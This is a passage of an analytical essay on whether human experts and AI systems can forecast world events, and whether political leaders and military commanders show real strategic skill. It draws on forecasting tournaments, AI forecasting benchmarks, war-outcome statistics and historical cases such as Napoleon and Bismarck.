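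Chang and colleagues found that people with more practice were more accurate, apart from any effect of the training. But the project did not assign practice at random, and the people who answered the most questions may have been the most motivated. The project's most secure findings were the effects of an hour of instruction and of teamwork. These fit Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that information about the task helps more than news of each outcome, and Friedman's two-minute lesson for officials.

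Ville Satopää and colleagues (2021) later analyzed how each method had worked in the tournament. They found that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters all reduced noise, meaning random variation in people's probabilities. In the lens model, less noise means greater consistency, so the volunteers had been forecasting less accurately than the environment allowed.

The scores may have helped the organizers more than they helped any one forecaster. Without scores, the organizers couldn't have known whom to put in the elite teams or whether the training worked. Most governments and armies keep no such records, so they can't tell their best forecasters from their most confident ones.

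### How far ahead can people see?

Even the best forecasters were less accurate about more distant events. *Superforecasting* reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but Tetlock's first study covered much longer horizons, and accuracy there fell close to chance at about five years.

Kahneman and Klein wrote only that long-term political forecasting was impossible, so a tournament about the next few months can't refute them. But it does weaken their inference from the failure of Tetlock's experts. Over several months, people with an hour's training did better than people without it, and many of the same people ranked at the top each year. Both results would be unlikely if there were nothing to learn. The earlier experts had no such training and no running scores, so the environment may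 not have been the only cause of their failure. The rejoinder's sixth premise is therefore too strong, at least for short-range political prediction.

A tournament can't provide fast feedback on forecasts that look more than a few years ahead. Someone who makes five-year forecasts and waits for the results before trying again gets eight rounds in a 40-year career. Researchers can only look up old long-range forecasts and see how they turned out.

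*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Tetlock and three colleagues, examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. The experts estimated the chance that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. These things change slowly, which gave the experts a better chance of being right than questions about elections or economic growth. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes than for nuclear weapons.

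The difference makes sense because a nuclear program needs reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build and which a specialist will know about, while a state can break up within months. But few countries acquired the bomb in this period, so the result depends on a handful of cases. The researchers also recalculated the scores for alternative histories. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

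The long-range evidence therefore suggests that expertise is fractionated. Some regularities in world politics last for decades, and specialists know a few of them, but a good record on one subject does not guarantee a good record on another.

### Machines that practise on the past

People who practise forecasting on past events, such as officers who study old battles, usually know the outcome already. A large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in text, doesn't have quite the same problem, because its training text ends on a certain date. Developers can ask it about later events, show it only the news from before each event, and reward it for accuracy. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues did this in *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), using questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. Their fairly small model matched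 or beat a leading OpenAI model of the time in accuracy and was better calibrated.

Practicing on resolved questions gives a model definite feedback on thousands of forecasts in a short time. But this practice doesn't simulate world politics, so the model can't change a president's decision and see what would have followed, whereas AlphaZero could go back and try a different move. The model also gets only one outcome for each question, however likely the alternative was.

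The strongest AI forecasters add a research procedure to a language model. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards old or irrelevant results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville describes how a forecasting system from the company Preseen researched two questions. For one, it read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. For the other, about the Pope's travels, it followed Vatican newsletters. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a stake in its success. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks humans often use judgment only because a full analysis would take too long,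 and that a machine can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

### ForecastBench

Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test of AI forecasters called ForecastBench. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The others are "market questions" from Polymarket and similar platforms, where people are already forecasting or betting on the answer.

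The test converts Brier scores on the halved scale into an index that runs from 0 to 100:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Tim Harford, in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), gives the scores as they stood in the autumn:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |
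| Constant 50 percent | 50 |

Harford remarks that ordinary people and language models score much closer to the chimp's 50 than to a perfect 100. Even the superforecasters, at 68.9, are less than 40 percent of the way from 50 to 100 on this index. Their advantage looks larger when measured by squared error, since 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, roughly 60 percent lower than the score for constant 50 percent forecasts.

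In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI had caught up on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system had now become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers the market result more significant, since dataset questions can be answered by looking up data and counting past cases, which suits a machine, while market questions often concern events with no close precedent.

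"Indistinguishable" means only that the test found no clear difference, so humans could easily still have a small lead. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, which means a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about four times in ten if Cassi and the humans were equally accurate.

AI improved faster than the superforecasters expected. In a survey published in February 2026, their median prediction was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. AI likely matched their score five months after the survey was published.

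### The frozen baseline

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The Good Judgment Project had found teams and updating valuable, so this round probably understates what superforecasters can do. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that the test was instead unfair to the models, because it compared one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

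The humans and the machines also answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the squared error of the forecast. A negative result means the forecaster did better than the market.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recalculated these results from the published data. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part in 2024, and 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. On these, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, which gives an adjusted score of −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.022 on a different, later set of questions. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty, with 95 percent intervals of −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters and −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi.

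The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it has promised a new round with superforecasters in the fall of 2026. Until those results arrive, "likely parity" depends on comparing human forecasts from 2024 with machine forecasts from 2026.

### Many entries and a helpful price

If enough systems enter a contest, one of them will do well by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who expected an AI to pass the human mark this way. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that, on market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better.

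Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close. Taken alone, Cassi has a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters have one of 0.017. Dominus thinks this treatment is fair because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the beginning, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had come top of the same leaderboard.

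Another doubt arises because ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price. The price is ten days old when they answer, but it is still a very good forecast. The institute had earlier found that the answers of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. ForecastBench also ran its own simple systems on the same market questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, they typically scored 51.5 without it, barely better than constant 50 percent forecasts, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9.

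So most of those simple systems' apparent knowledge of the world came from people who had bet on the answer. The strongest systems may be different, since Cassi's index on these questions was 76.6, well above the score for copying the price. A system whose forecast matches the price may not have copied it, because two good forecasters of the same event will often give similar numbers. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.

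*Not So Fast* also describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based figures. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. But one correct forecast doesn't show that 100 percent confidence was justified, and the Federal Reserve announces its intentions far more openly than most foreign governments do.

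### Bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cleaner contest called FutureEval, in which humans and machines answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the procedure. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site, get three days for each question. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so a lucky streak against the professionals can't get a bot onto the team. It then pools the forecasts on each side, usually by taking the median, and compares the teams:

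score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero means equal performance, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Ben Wilson, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the newest result on December 1, 2026:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
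| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −6.5 to 6 |

(The last interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.)

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70 percent chance, the bots typically gave it about 57 percent. At −1.25 the bots gave it about 69 percent, and at −0.26 almost exactly 70. The bots didn't clearly improve during the first four seasons, then closed nearly the whole gap within a year. The professionals have won every season, but their last two wins could easily be due to chance.

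The humans did better in the individual results. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking in spring, and six in summer, including the first four. But they could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so each one's score benefited from the others' work.

A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Pooling forecasts reduces random errors, but it can't make up for weak forecasters or mistakes that most of them share.

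Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that is open to anyone. Humans finished first and second in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third, according to Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won for the first time that summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

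A Cup victory is weaker evidence than the FutureEval scores, because luck can matter a lot over only fifty questions and many entrants answer just a few of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3 percent. That rank partly reflects how many questions the bot answered, since it also came 33rd, below the middle, among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of them.

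### Elections, wars and long horizons

All the Good Judgment Project's questions were about world affairs, but the AI contests mix politics with sport, business and the weather. Good Judgment complains that even ForecastBench's market questions include one on whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. An AI that forecast petrol prices very well and wars poorly could still get a good average score.

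The published results separate topics only indirectly, by question type. In the spring FutureEval season, the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions, such as the price of gasoline, and lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions, the usual form for political events. This would fit with machines being better with data and people slightly better with judgment. But there were only 63 yes-or-no questions and even fewer numerical ones, on all kinds of subjects, and Metaculus warns against relying on the split. The Cup did include political questions, such as who would win Nepal's elections and whether the United States would attack Iran, but it produces a single ranking across all its questions.

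ForecastBench includes questions about armed conflict based on data from ACLED, a project that records battles, riots and protests around the world. Forecasters predict whether a country will have more such events in the coming weeks than its recent average. They can do well by knowing how often violence continues at its present level. Generals and presidents lose their reputations over very different judgments, such as whether an army will break or an enemy will negotiate.

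Most of the long-range questions have not resolved. ForecastBench collects forecasts for dates up to ten years away, so its first ten-year results will arrive in 2034. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that forecasting platforms are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions, but that it is unclear whether this carries over to long horizons and vague concepts. Short-range calibration is also uneven. An October 2026 EconoTimes report, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

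Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines rely on the past, and that humans will keep an advantage when data are sparse and conditions are changing. Recent forecasts about AI suggest that humans have the same problem. Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), compared forecasts with 18 months of developments in AI and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. Forecasts based on how often events happened in the past work well until the rate changes, and wars often begin when something has changed.

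A decision maker also needs forecasts that depend on his own choice, such as how likely an enemy is to attack if he sends troops to the border and how likely if he doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

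Such forecasts are also hard to score when humans make them, because only one of the two choices ever happens. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If leaders send troops mainly when they already expect an attack, attacks will follow deployments more often than they follow inaction, even if the troops deter some of them. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building and defending a civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure that decision's true effect.

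## How well do leaders and commanders choose?

A leader who has a good forecast must still choose what to do. A president who knows that an invasion has a 60 percent chance of success must decide whether those odds are good enough and whether another plan would work better.

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), Richard Betts, a former National Security Council staff member, asks whether anyone can make these choices well. He expects a good strategy to add value to a country's resources, so a country that wins because it has five times as many tanks hasn't shown any strategic skill. To show skill, it has to get more out of its tanks than an ordinary plan would. Betts answers ten arguments that strategy is an illusion.

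### Luck and genius

One of these arguments is that people can't tell genius from luck. In May 1940, as France was collapsing, some members of Britain's war cabinet wanted to explore peace terms, but Winston Churchill insisted that Britain fight on. He expected Germany's economy to crack and the United States to enter the war soon, and he was wrong about both. But Britain survived, and historians now count his choice among the great decisions of the century. In June 1941 Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. Several gambles he had taken against his generals' advice had paid off, and many British and American officials also thought the Soviets would last only weeks or months. The invasion now looks like madness because the Soviets held out.

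General Douglas MacArthur had a major victory and a major defeat within ten weeks. In September 1950 he landed troops at Inchon, where tides of about 30 feet left only a few hours a day for getting ashore. He had called the landing a 5,000-to-1 gamble, but it routed the North Korean army. In November he advanced toward the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, confident that China would not intervene in strength. The Chinese army then drove his forces back past Seoul.

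Betts answers that a strategy is a bet, and that whether a bet is reasonable depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A long shot may be the right choice if the alternatives are bad enough, as Churchill thought they were. We can also judge a decision by what the leader could have known at the time. By that standard, MacArthur's advance to the Yalu was a worse bet than his landing at Inchon. His troops had captured Chinese soldiers in October, and a Chinese force had badly beaten an American regiment at the start of November. Before Inchon, intelligence had correctly reported that the port had few defenders. Historians can't turn such comparisons into a score, but they can sometimes tell whether a failure came from a poor decision or from bad luck.

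Another argument is that results hardly ever follow plans, because war is too complex and the enemy is working to disrupt the plans. Betts replies that if nothing in war were predictable, there would be no point in studying it. Some plans do work. In June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours, much as they had rehearsed. But that was the opening attack of a short war, and plans for what should follow a victory have a much worse record.

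Karl Walling (2015), in a review also called *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, describes several of the other arguments, which Betts had updated for a later book. One is that leaders may not understand their own motives. Another is that armies turn their routines into ends in themselves. A third is that democracies compromise, and half of a plan may be worse than none. Betts quotes Clausewitz's remark that nobody who wants to cross a wide ditch begins by jumping halfway. Betts thinks the Clinton administration made this mistake in Somalia and the Balkans, where it sent enough troops to put Americans in danger but too few to achieve anything decisive.

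Betts concludes that each argument is only partly right, so strategy is possible. But it can go wrong in so many ways that he calls the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy "weak at best". He advises leaders to fight only when the stakes are very high, and then with concentrated force and a simple plan. A simple plan has fewer steps that can fail. If each step has an 85 percent chance of working and all of them must work, a three-step plan succeeds 61 percent of the time and a ten-step plan succeeds 20 percent of the time. Officers could therefore be competent at every step and still fail repeatedly, unless they can repair a plan as it breaks.

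### How often do attackers win?

Other researchers have counted how often the states that start wars win them. A state that starts a war can usually pick the time and the opponent, so if leaders choose well, initiators should win most of the time. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, apply this test and treat every war an initiator fails to win as a miscalculation. Wang and Ray (1994), in *Beginners and Winners*, went back five centuries but counted only wars that involved great powers. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, uses his own data on wars of great and rising powers. An older count by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita is the most favorable to initiators.

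| Researchers | Wars | Share that initiators won |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita | 58 wars between states, 1815–1974 | 72 percent |
| Wang and Ray | About 105 wars involving great powers, 1495–1991 | 52 to 56 percent in each of the first three centuries, then 74 and 67 percent |
| Lindley and Schildkraut | 79 wars between states, 1815–1991 | 55 percent overall, 73 percent through 1900, 43 percent afterward |
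| Lebow | Wars of great and rising powers since 1648 | About half |

The figures differ partly because researchers disagree about who started a war. Lindley and Schildkraut usually count the state that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator. One standard database instead lists the state that took the first military action of any kind, which for the Second World War is Poland. Overall, initiators won between 46 and 62 percent of the 79 wars that Lindley and Schildkraut studied, depending on how starting and winning are defined.

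Draws matter even more for the recent decline in initiators' success. Lindley and Schildkraut find that initiators won only a third of the 23 wars after 1945, and conclude that miscalculation has come to dominate decisions for war. But in one of the two databases they average, initiators won eight of these wars, lost nine and drew six, so they won 47 percent of the wars that had a winner. That is still a clear drop from the nineteenth century, when initiators won 25 wars, lost 7 and drew none. The newer record looks more like even odds than systematic miscalculation, though even odds are poor given how much a war destroys.

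Victories may also come from strength rather than good judgment. Initiators that were at least three times as strong as their targets won 62 percent of their wars. The 30 initiators that were no stronger than their targets won about half of theirs, which could mean that their leaders chose the moment well or that the measure of strength is poor. That measure combines population, steel production, energy use and military size, and the military figures are missing for at least one side in 32 of the 79 wars.

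### Winning a war and getting what one wanted

Most of these counts define winning narrowly. Dan Reiter (2010) explains in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* that researchers usually judge which side better achieved its military goals by the end of the war. By this method, Germany beat Poland and France in the Second World War, and Iraq beat Kuwait in 1990. Reiter defends the method because people can agree on who destroyed whose army. Long-term benefits are harder to judge, and assessments of them may change over time, as they did after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

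That choice suits a study of armies, but it leaves out political goals, which are most of what strategy is for. Lebow also found that initiators reached these goals in only about a quarter of their wars since 1648. If most of those successes followed military victories, an initiator that won its war had only about an even chance of getting what it had fought for. This figure is the strongest evidence against the view that leaders are good at strategy.

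A leader could still reasonably accept poor odds for a large enough prize. Suppose that peace is worth 0, success is worth V and failure costs L. Starting a war with a 25 percent chance of success makes sense only if

0.25 × V > 0.75 × L, or V > 3L

So the value of the goal has to be more than three times the harm failure would do. That may be true for a country fighting for its survival, but it is hard to believe about many wars in Lebow's data.

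Lebow's newer data set covers 88 interventions and wars since 1945, and he finds miscalculation in nearly three quarters of them. Leaders misjudged the other side's strength or resolve, planned only for the first stage, and often had no fallback. He says the information they needed was often available and they ignored it. But he knew how each case had ended when he judged it, and a failed plan nearly always contains something that looks like a miscalculation afterward. The data also leave out every leader who considered a war and wisely decided against it.

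Leaders can lose a war without having misjudged their chances. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, argues that top American officials knew in advance that escalation in Vietnam would lead to a long and costly stalemate. President Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic program. Anwar Sadat probably didn't expect to defeat Israel when he attacked in 1973. He wanted to create enough international pressure to regain the territory Egypt had lost in 1967, and by 1982 Egypt had recovered the Sinai peninsula. Lindley and Schildkraut acknowledge this case, but their test would still count a military defeat for Egypt as a miscalculation, even though Sadat's strategy was very successful on his own terms.

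Elected leaders seem to choose better than unelected ones. *Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam, 2002) found that democracies had won about 80 percent of their wars since 1816, and an even larger share of the wars they started. Reiter gives two reasons. Voters punish a leader who loses a war, so elected leaders start one only when they are very confident of winning. They also get better information, because newspapers and opposition parties can criticize a bad plan and officers can report bad news without being imprisoned.

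Democracies have often been rich and had strong allies, which might explain much of their success in war. But Reiter also discusses four wars that democracies won although the balance of material power suggested they would lose: Poland's war with Soviet Russia in 1920 and Israel's wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982. If he is right about these, their leaders and soldiers got more out of their resources than one would expect. The 1982 war is a doubtful strategic success, since Israel's army won its battles in Lebanon but then stayed there for 18 years. Downes also objects that Reiter and Stam left out draws, among them Vietnam, and doubts that democracy makes victory more likely.

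### Overconfidence and attack

The officials Friedman studied were extremely overconfident about facts, and a 2006 experiment suggests that overconfident people are more likely to start wars. The political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues had 200 people play the leaders of invented countries in a dispute over diamonds. Players could negotiate, build up their forces or attack. Before the game, each player guessed how they would rank among the 200.

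If everyone had guessed their rank correctly, the average guess would have been about 100. According to a New Scientist report that the blog Innovation Principles (2006) reposted, players who launched unprovoked attacks had ranked themselves 60th on average, and those who avoided war had ranked themselves 75th. Both groups were too optimistic, the attackers more so. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women, but within each sex, testosterone levels didn't predict how well players expected to do.

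This fits Lebow's account of leaders who see what they want to see. But the experiment was a game, without the advisers and months of discussion that usually precede a real war. It also didn't randomly vary how confident players were, so a taste for fighting could have caused both the high guesses and the attacks.

Overconfidence may even help states win. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman 2011) describes a computer model in which many states compete for territory, some with accurate estimates of their own strength and others with inflated ones. The overconfident states came to dominate. They attacked more often, so they took some chances that cautious states wrongly passed up, and they were more likely to gang up on a weak neighbor. The result depends on the model's assumptions about the losses and gains from conquest, and Lebow argues that conquest now brings far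 less than it once did. Still, the model raises a possible problem for the reply from human success, because the states that dominate a region may be the few winners among many reckless gamblers, with little skill in choosing when to fight.

### Can a general beat the odds?

Commanders fight battles more often than leaders start wars, so their records are somewhat easier to test. In 2017 the analyst Ethan Arsht rated generals with a baseball statistic, wins above replacement, which compares a player with an ordinary substitute. We Are The Mighty's *The 10 best generals of all time, determined by statistical analysis* describes how he collected data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia. For each battle he estimated the chance that an average general would have won with the same forces, mainly from the numbers on each side. If that chance was 30 percent, the general gained 0.7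 points for a win and lost 0.3 for a defeat.

Napoleon came first. He won 38 of his 43 battles and scored about 16.7, so an average general in his place would have won about 21. Julius Caesar came second with about 7.4. The 150-battle calculation was for a commander who wins 60 percent of the time, but Napoleon won 88 percent, which is much easier to distinguish from luck. A general with even odds in every battle would win at least 38 of 43 about once in eight million careers. Even if all 6,619 generals had fought 43 battles each, the chance that any of them would do so well by luck would be less than one in a thousand.

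Luck is therefore a poor explanation of Napoleon's record, but his generalship isn't the only alternative. His battles weren't independent trials, since he fought many of them with the same experienced army and talented marshals. Arsht's method credits the general with everything except the size of his forces. It also puts Robert E. Lee slightly below average, although many historians admire how long he held off larger armies.

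Napoleon also shows the limits of winning battles. He invaded Russia in 1812, lost most of his army there, and was in exile two years later. In *Do Generals Matter?*, the historian Cathal Nolan (2019) was surprised to conclude that generals matter far less in war than most people believe. He argues that the side that could endure longer won most wars between great powers, and that famous victories distract readers from this.

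A better way to isolate a commander's contribution is to see what happens when the same unit gets a new commander. *Frontline Leadership* (2025) does this for captains in the Union Army during the American Civil War, each of whom led a company of about 100 men. The data cover 2.2 million soldiers week by week. According to UCLA Anderson Review, there were 9,530 companies, which had an average of 3.5 captains each over the war, so the study could compare successive captains of the same company.

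The University of Warwick's *What makes an effective leader?* measured each captain's quality by how many of his men deserted in weeks without combat, after allowing for the characteristics of the company. In major battles, desertion was nearly 42 percent lower under high-quality captains. Because the ratings came from weeks without combat, a captain couldn't earn a good one through luck in battle. The army hadn't given the better captains better companies, and the effect also appeared when captains changed more or less by chance. Good captains were also more likely to die in battle themselves, so they weren't keeping their men by avoiding danger.

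This is much stronger evidence than any list of great generals, but it concerns holding a company together, not choosing where or whether to fight. The captains' wealth, education and occupation before the war didn't predict their ability, but the researchers saw some signs that captains improved with practice. A captain lives with his men and sees within days how they respond to him, so Kahneman and Klein would expect people to learn this part of war.

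Nobody has a data set like this for strategy, but the Union's main army in the east, the Army of the Potomac, offers a rough comparison. It fought Robert E. Lee under four commanders in 1862 and 1863, usually with more men, and none of them destroyed Lee's army. Ulysses S. Grant took charge of the campaign in 1864. After losing more than 17,000 men in the Wilderness that May, he marched south around Lee instead of pulling back as earlier commanders had, and Lee surrendered 11 months later. Grant's choice seems to have mattered. But Lee's army was weaker by then, and Grant, as general in chief, could order simultaneous attacks on the rest of the Confederacy.

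### A statesman who got what he wanted

Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, has perhaps the best claim to skill in strategy. Under him Prussia fought Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. It won all three wars and achieved its main political aim in each. At Lebow's rate of one success in four, a leader would succeed three times in a row with a probability of 1/64. If a hundred leaders had each fought three wars, we would expect one or two to match Bismarck by luck alone.

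Bismarck's decisions are better evidence than his record. Before each war, he made sure that no other great power would help his opponent. After Prussia beat the Austrian army in 1866, the king and some of his generals wanted to march on Vienna and take Austrian land. Bismarck expected that this would give Austria more reason to seek revenge, so he talked them out of it. Austria stayed neutral when Prussia fought France four years later. In 1871, however, Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, which left France with a lasting grievance.

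Cases like this make it hard to believe that strategy is only luck, but we can't tell from them how common such skill is, because historians choose them for their success. A less famous minister may have reasoned as well as Bismarck and lost.

### Can campaign professionals pick a persuasive message?

In politics, unlike in war, researchers can test professional judgment against a randomized experiment. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured how much 172 messages on 21 political issues changed people's opinions. They then asked 1,524 people who worked in politics, and a sample of the public, to predict the results.

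The professionals in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65 percent had more than ten years in politics and 91 percent had helped to develop political messages. Yet both they and members of the public did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade. The professionals' one advantage was a realistic idea of how persuadable people are in general, while the public thought messages worked better than they do. About 72 percent of the professionals were Democrats, so the result is weaker evidence about Republican consultants.

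The professionals may do badly because the differences between advertisements are too small to notice. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a complete archive of advertising tests that American campaigns had run in 2018 and 2020. Some advertisements were a little more persuasive than others, but common theories of persuasion didn't reliably predict which. Suppose one advertisement wins over 2 percent of viewers and another 3 percent. No consultant can learn to spot that difference from experience, because in an evenly divided electorate a campaign would need to test each advertisement on about 39,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

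Hewitt and colleagues conclude that large experiments help campaigns persuade voters, and that the benefit goes mainly to campaigns with enough money to show the advertisements that test best widely. A campaign can therefore choose its messages well even if nobody in it has good intuition about them.

Experts do better on some related tasks. In *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* (2024), 1,181 people predicted the results of an experiment on ways to reduce support for political violence and hostility between parties. Academics and practitioners both predicted more accurately than the public. Practitioners were better at identifying what would work best, and academics at identifying what would fail. *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022) found that academics and practitioners also predicted the effects of seven health messages better than laypeople did, although all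 three groups overestimated the effects. Experts may have had more to base their predictions on in the experiment on party hostility, because the methods it compared differed much more than 172 short political messages do.

### Do elites decide differently from the public?

If leaders had learned strategic skill from experience, we might expect them to respond differently from ordinary people to the same decision. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered experiments that researchers had run on both groups. In a typical one, half the participants read that a hostile country is a democracy, half read that it is a dictatorship, and all then say whether they would support a strike. Kertzer examined whether such a change in the facts shifted the answers of elites and the public by different amounts.

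*Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* reports that only 19 of his 162 comparisons between elites and the public, or 11.7 percent, showed a statistically significant difference, and that this finding survived many further checks. Kertzer also found that the two groups held similar views on foreign policy once he allowed for demographic differences. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to who the elites are rather than to their expertise.

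Elites are hard to recruit, and small samples can hide real differences. An experiment that splits 200 officials into two groups would often miss a gap of 10 percentage points between their response and the public's. These studies also compare the decisions of officials and the public without measuring how good those decisions are. Similar choices don't show equal skill, since a grandmaster and a beginner would both take an undefended queen. And a short written scenario leaves out most of what an experienced leader might use, such as knowing which ally is bluffing or which general exaggerates.

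Leaders also have to judge what their own public thinks, and researchers can check these judgments against surveys. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 4,852 foreign policy leaders and 13,687 other Americans. The leaders thought the public was more isolationist than it was, under four presidents. A leader who believes this may reject a treaty or a deployment that voters would have accepted, and will then never see how they would have reacted. Pollsters regularly publish the correct figures, so the leaders could have corrected this mistake.

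## Does a poor record show a lack of strategic skill?

The records of experts, leaders and commanders look poor. Tetlock's experts usually did slightly worse than simple rules, Friedman's officials were extremely overconfident, and by Lebow's count, states that started wars won only about half of them. According to the rejoinder's eighth premise, results like these are evidence that people lack strategic skill. But very skilled people can also have mediocre records when they compete against each other, as they do in chess tournaments.

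### Equal opponents

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is d points above her opponent's, her expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the formula, two players with equal ratings (d = 0) each have an expected score of 0.50, and a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and fewer than about five people at a time are rated above 2800, according to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016). Two amateurs rated 1200 would each expect to score 0.50 against the other, and so would two of the world's best players if their ratings were equal. But an amateur rated 1200 would score only about one point in 10,000 games against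 a player rated 2800.

An Elo prediction depends only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023) describes this as a general property of the kind of model behind Elo ratings. We therefore can't judge how good a group is from its members' results against each other. Attackers could have won half of their wars whether all the generals in history were brilliant or all were hopeless.

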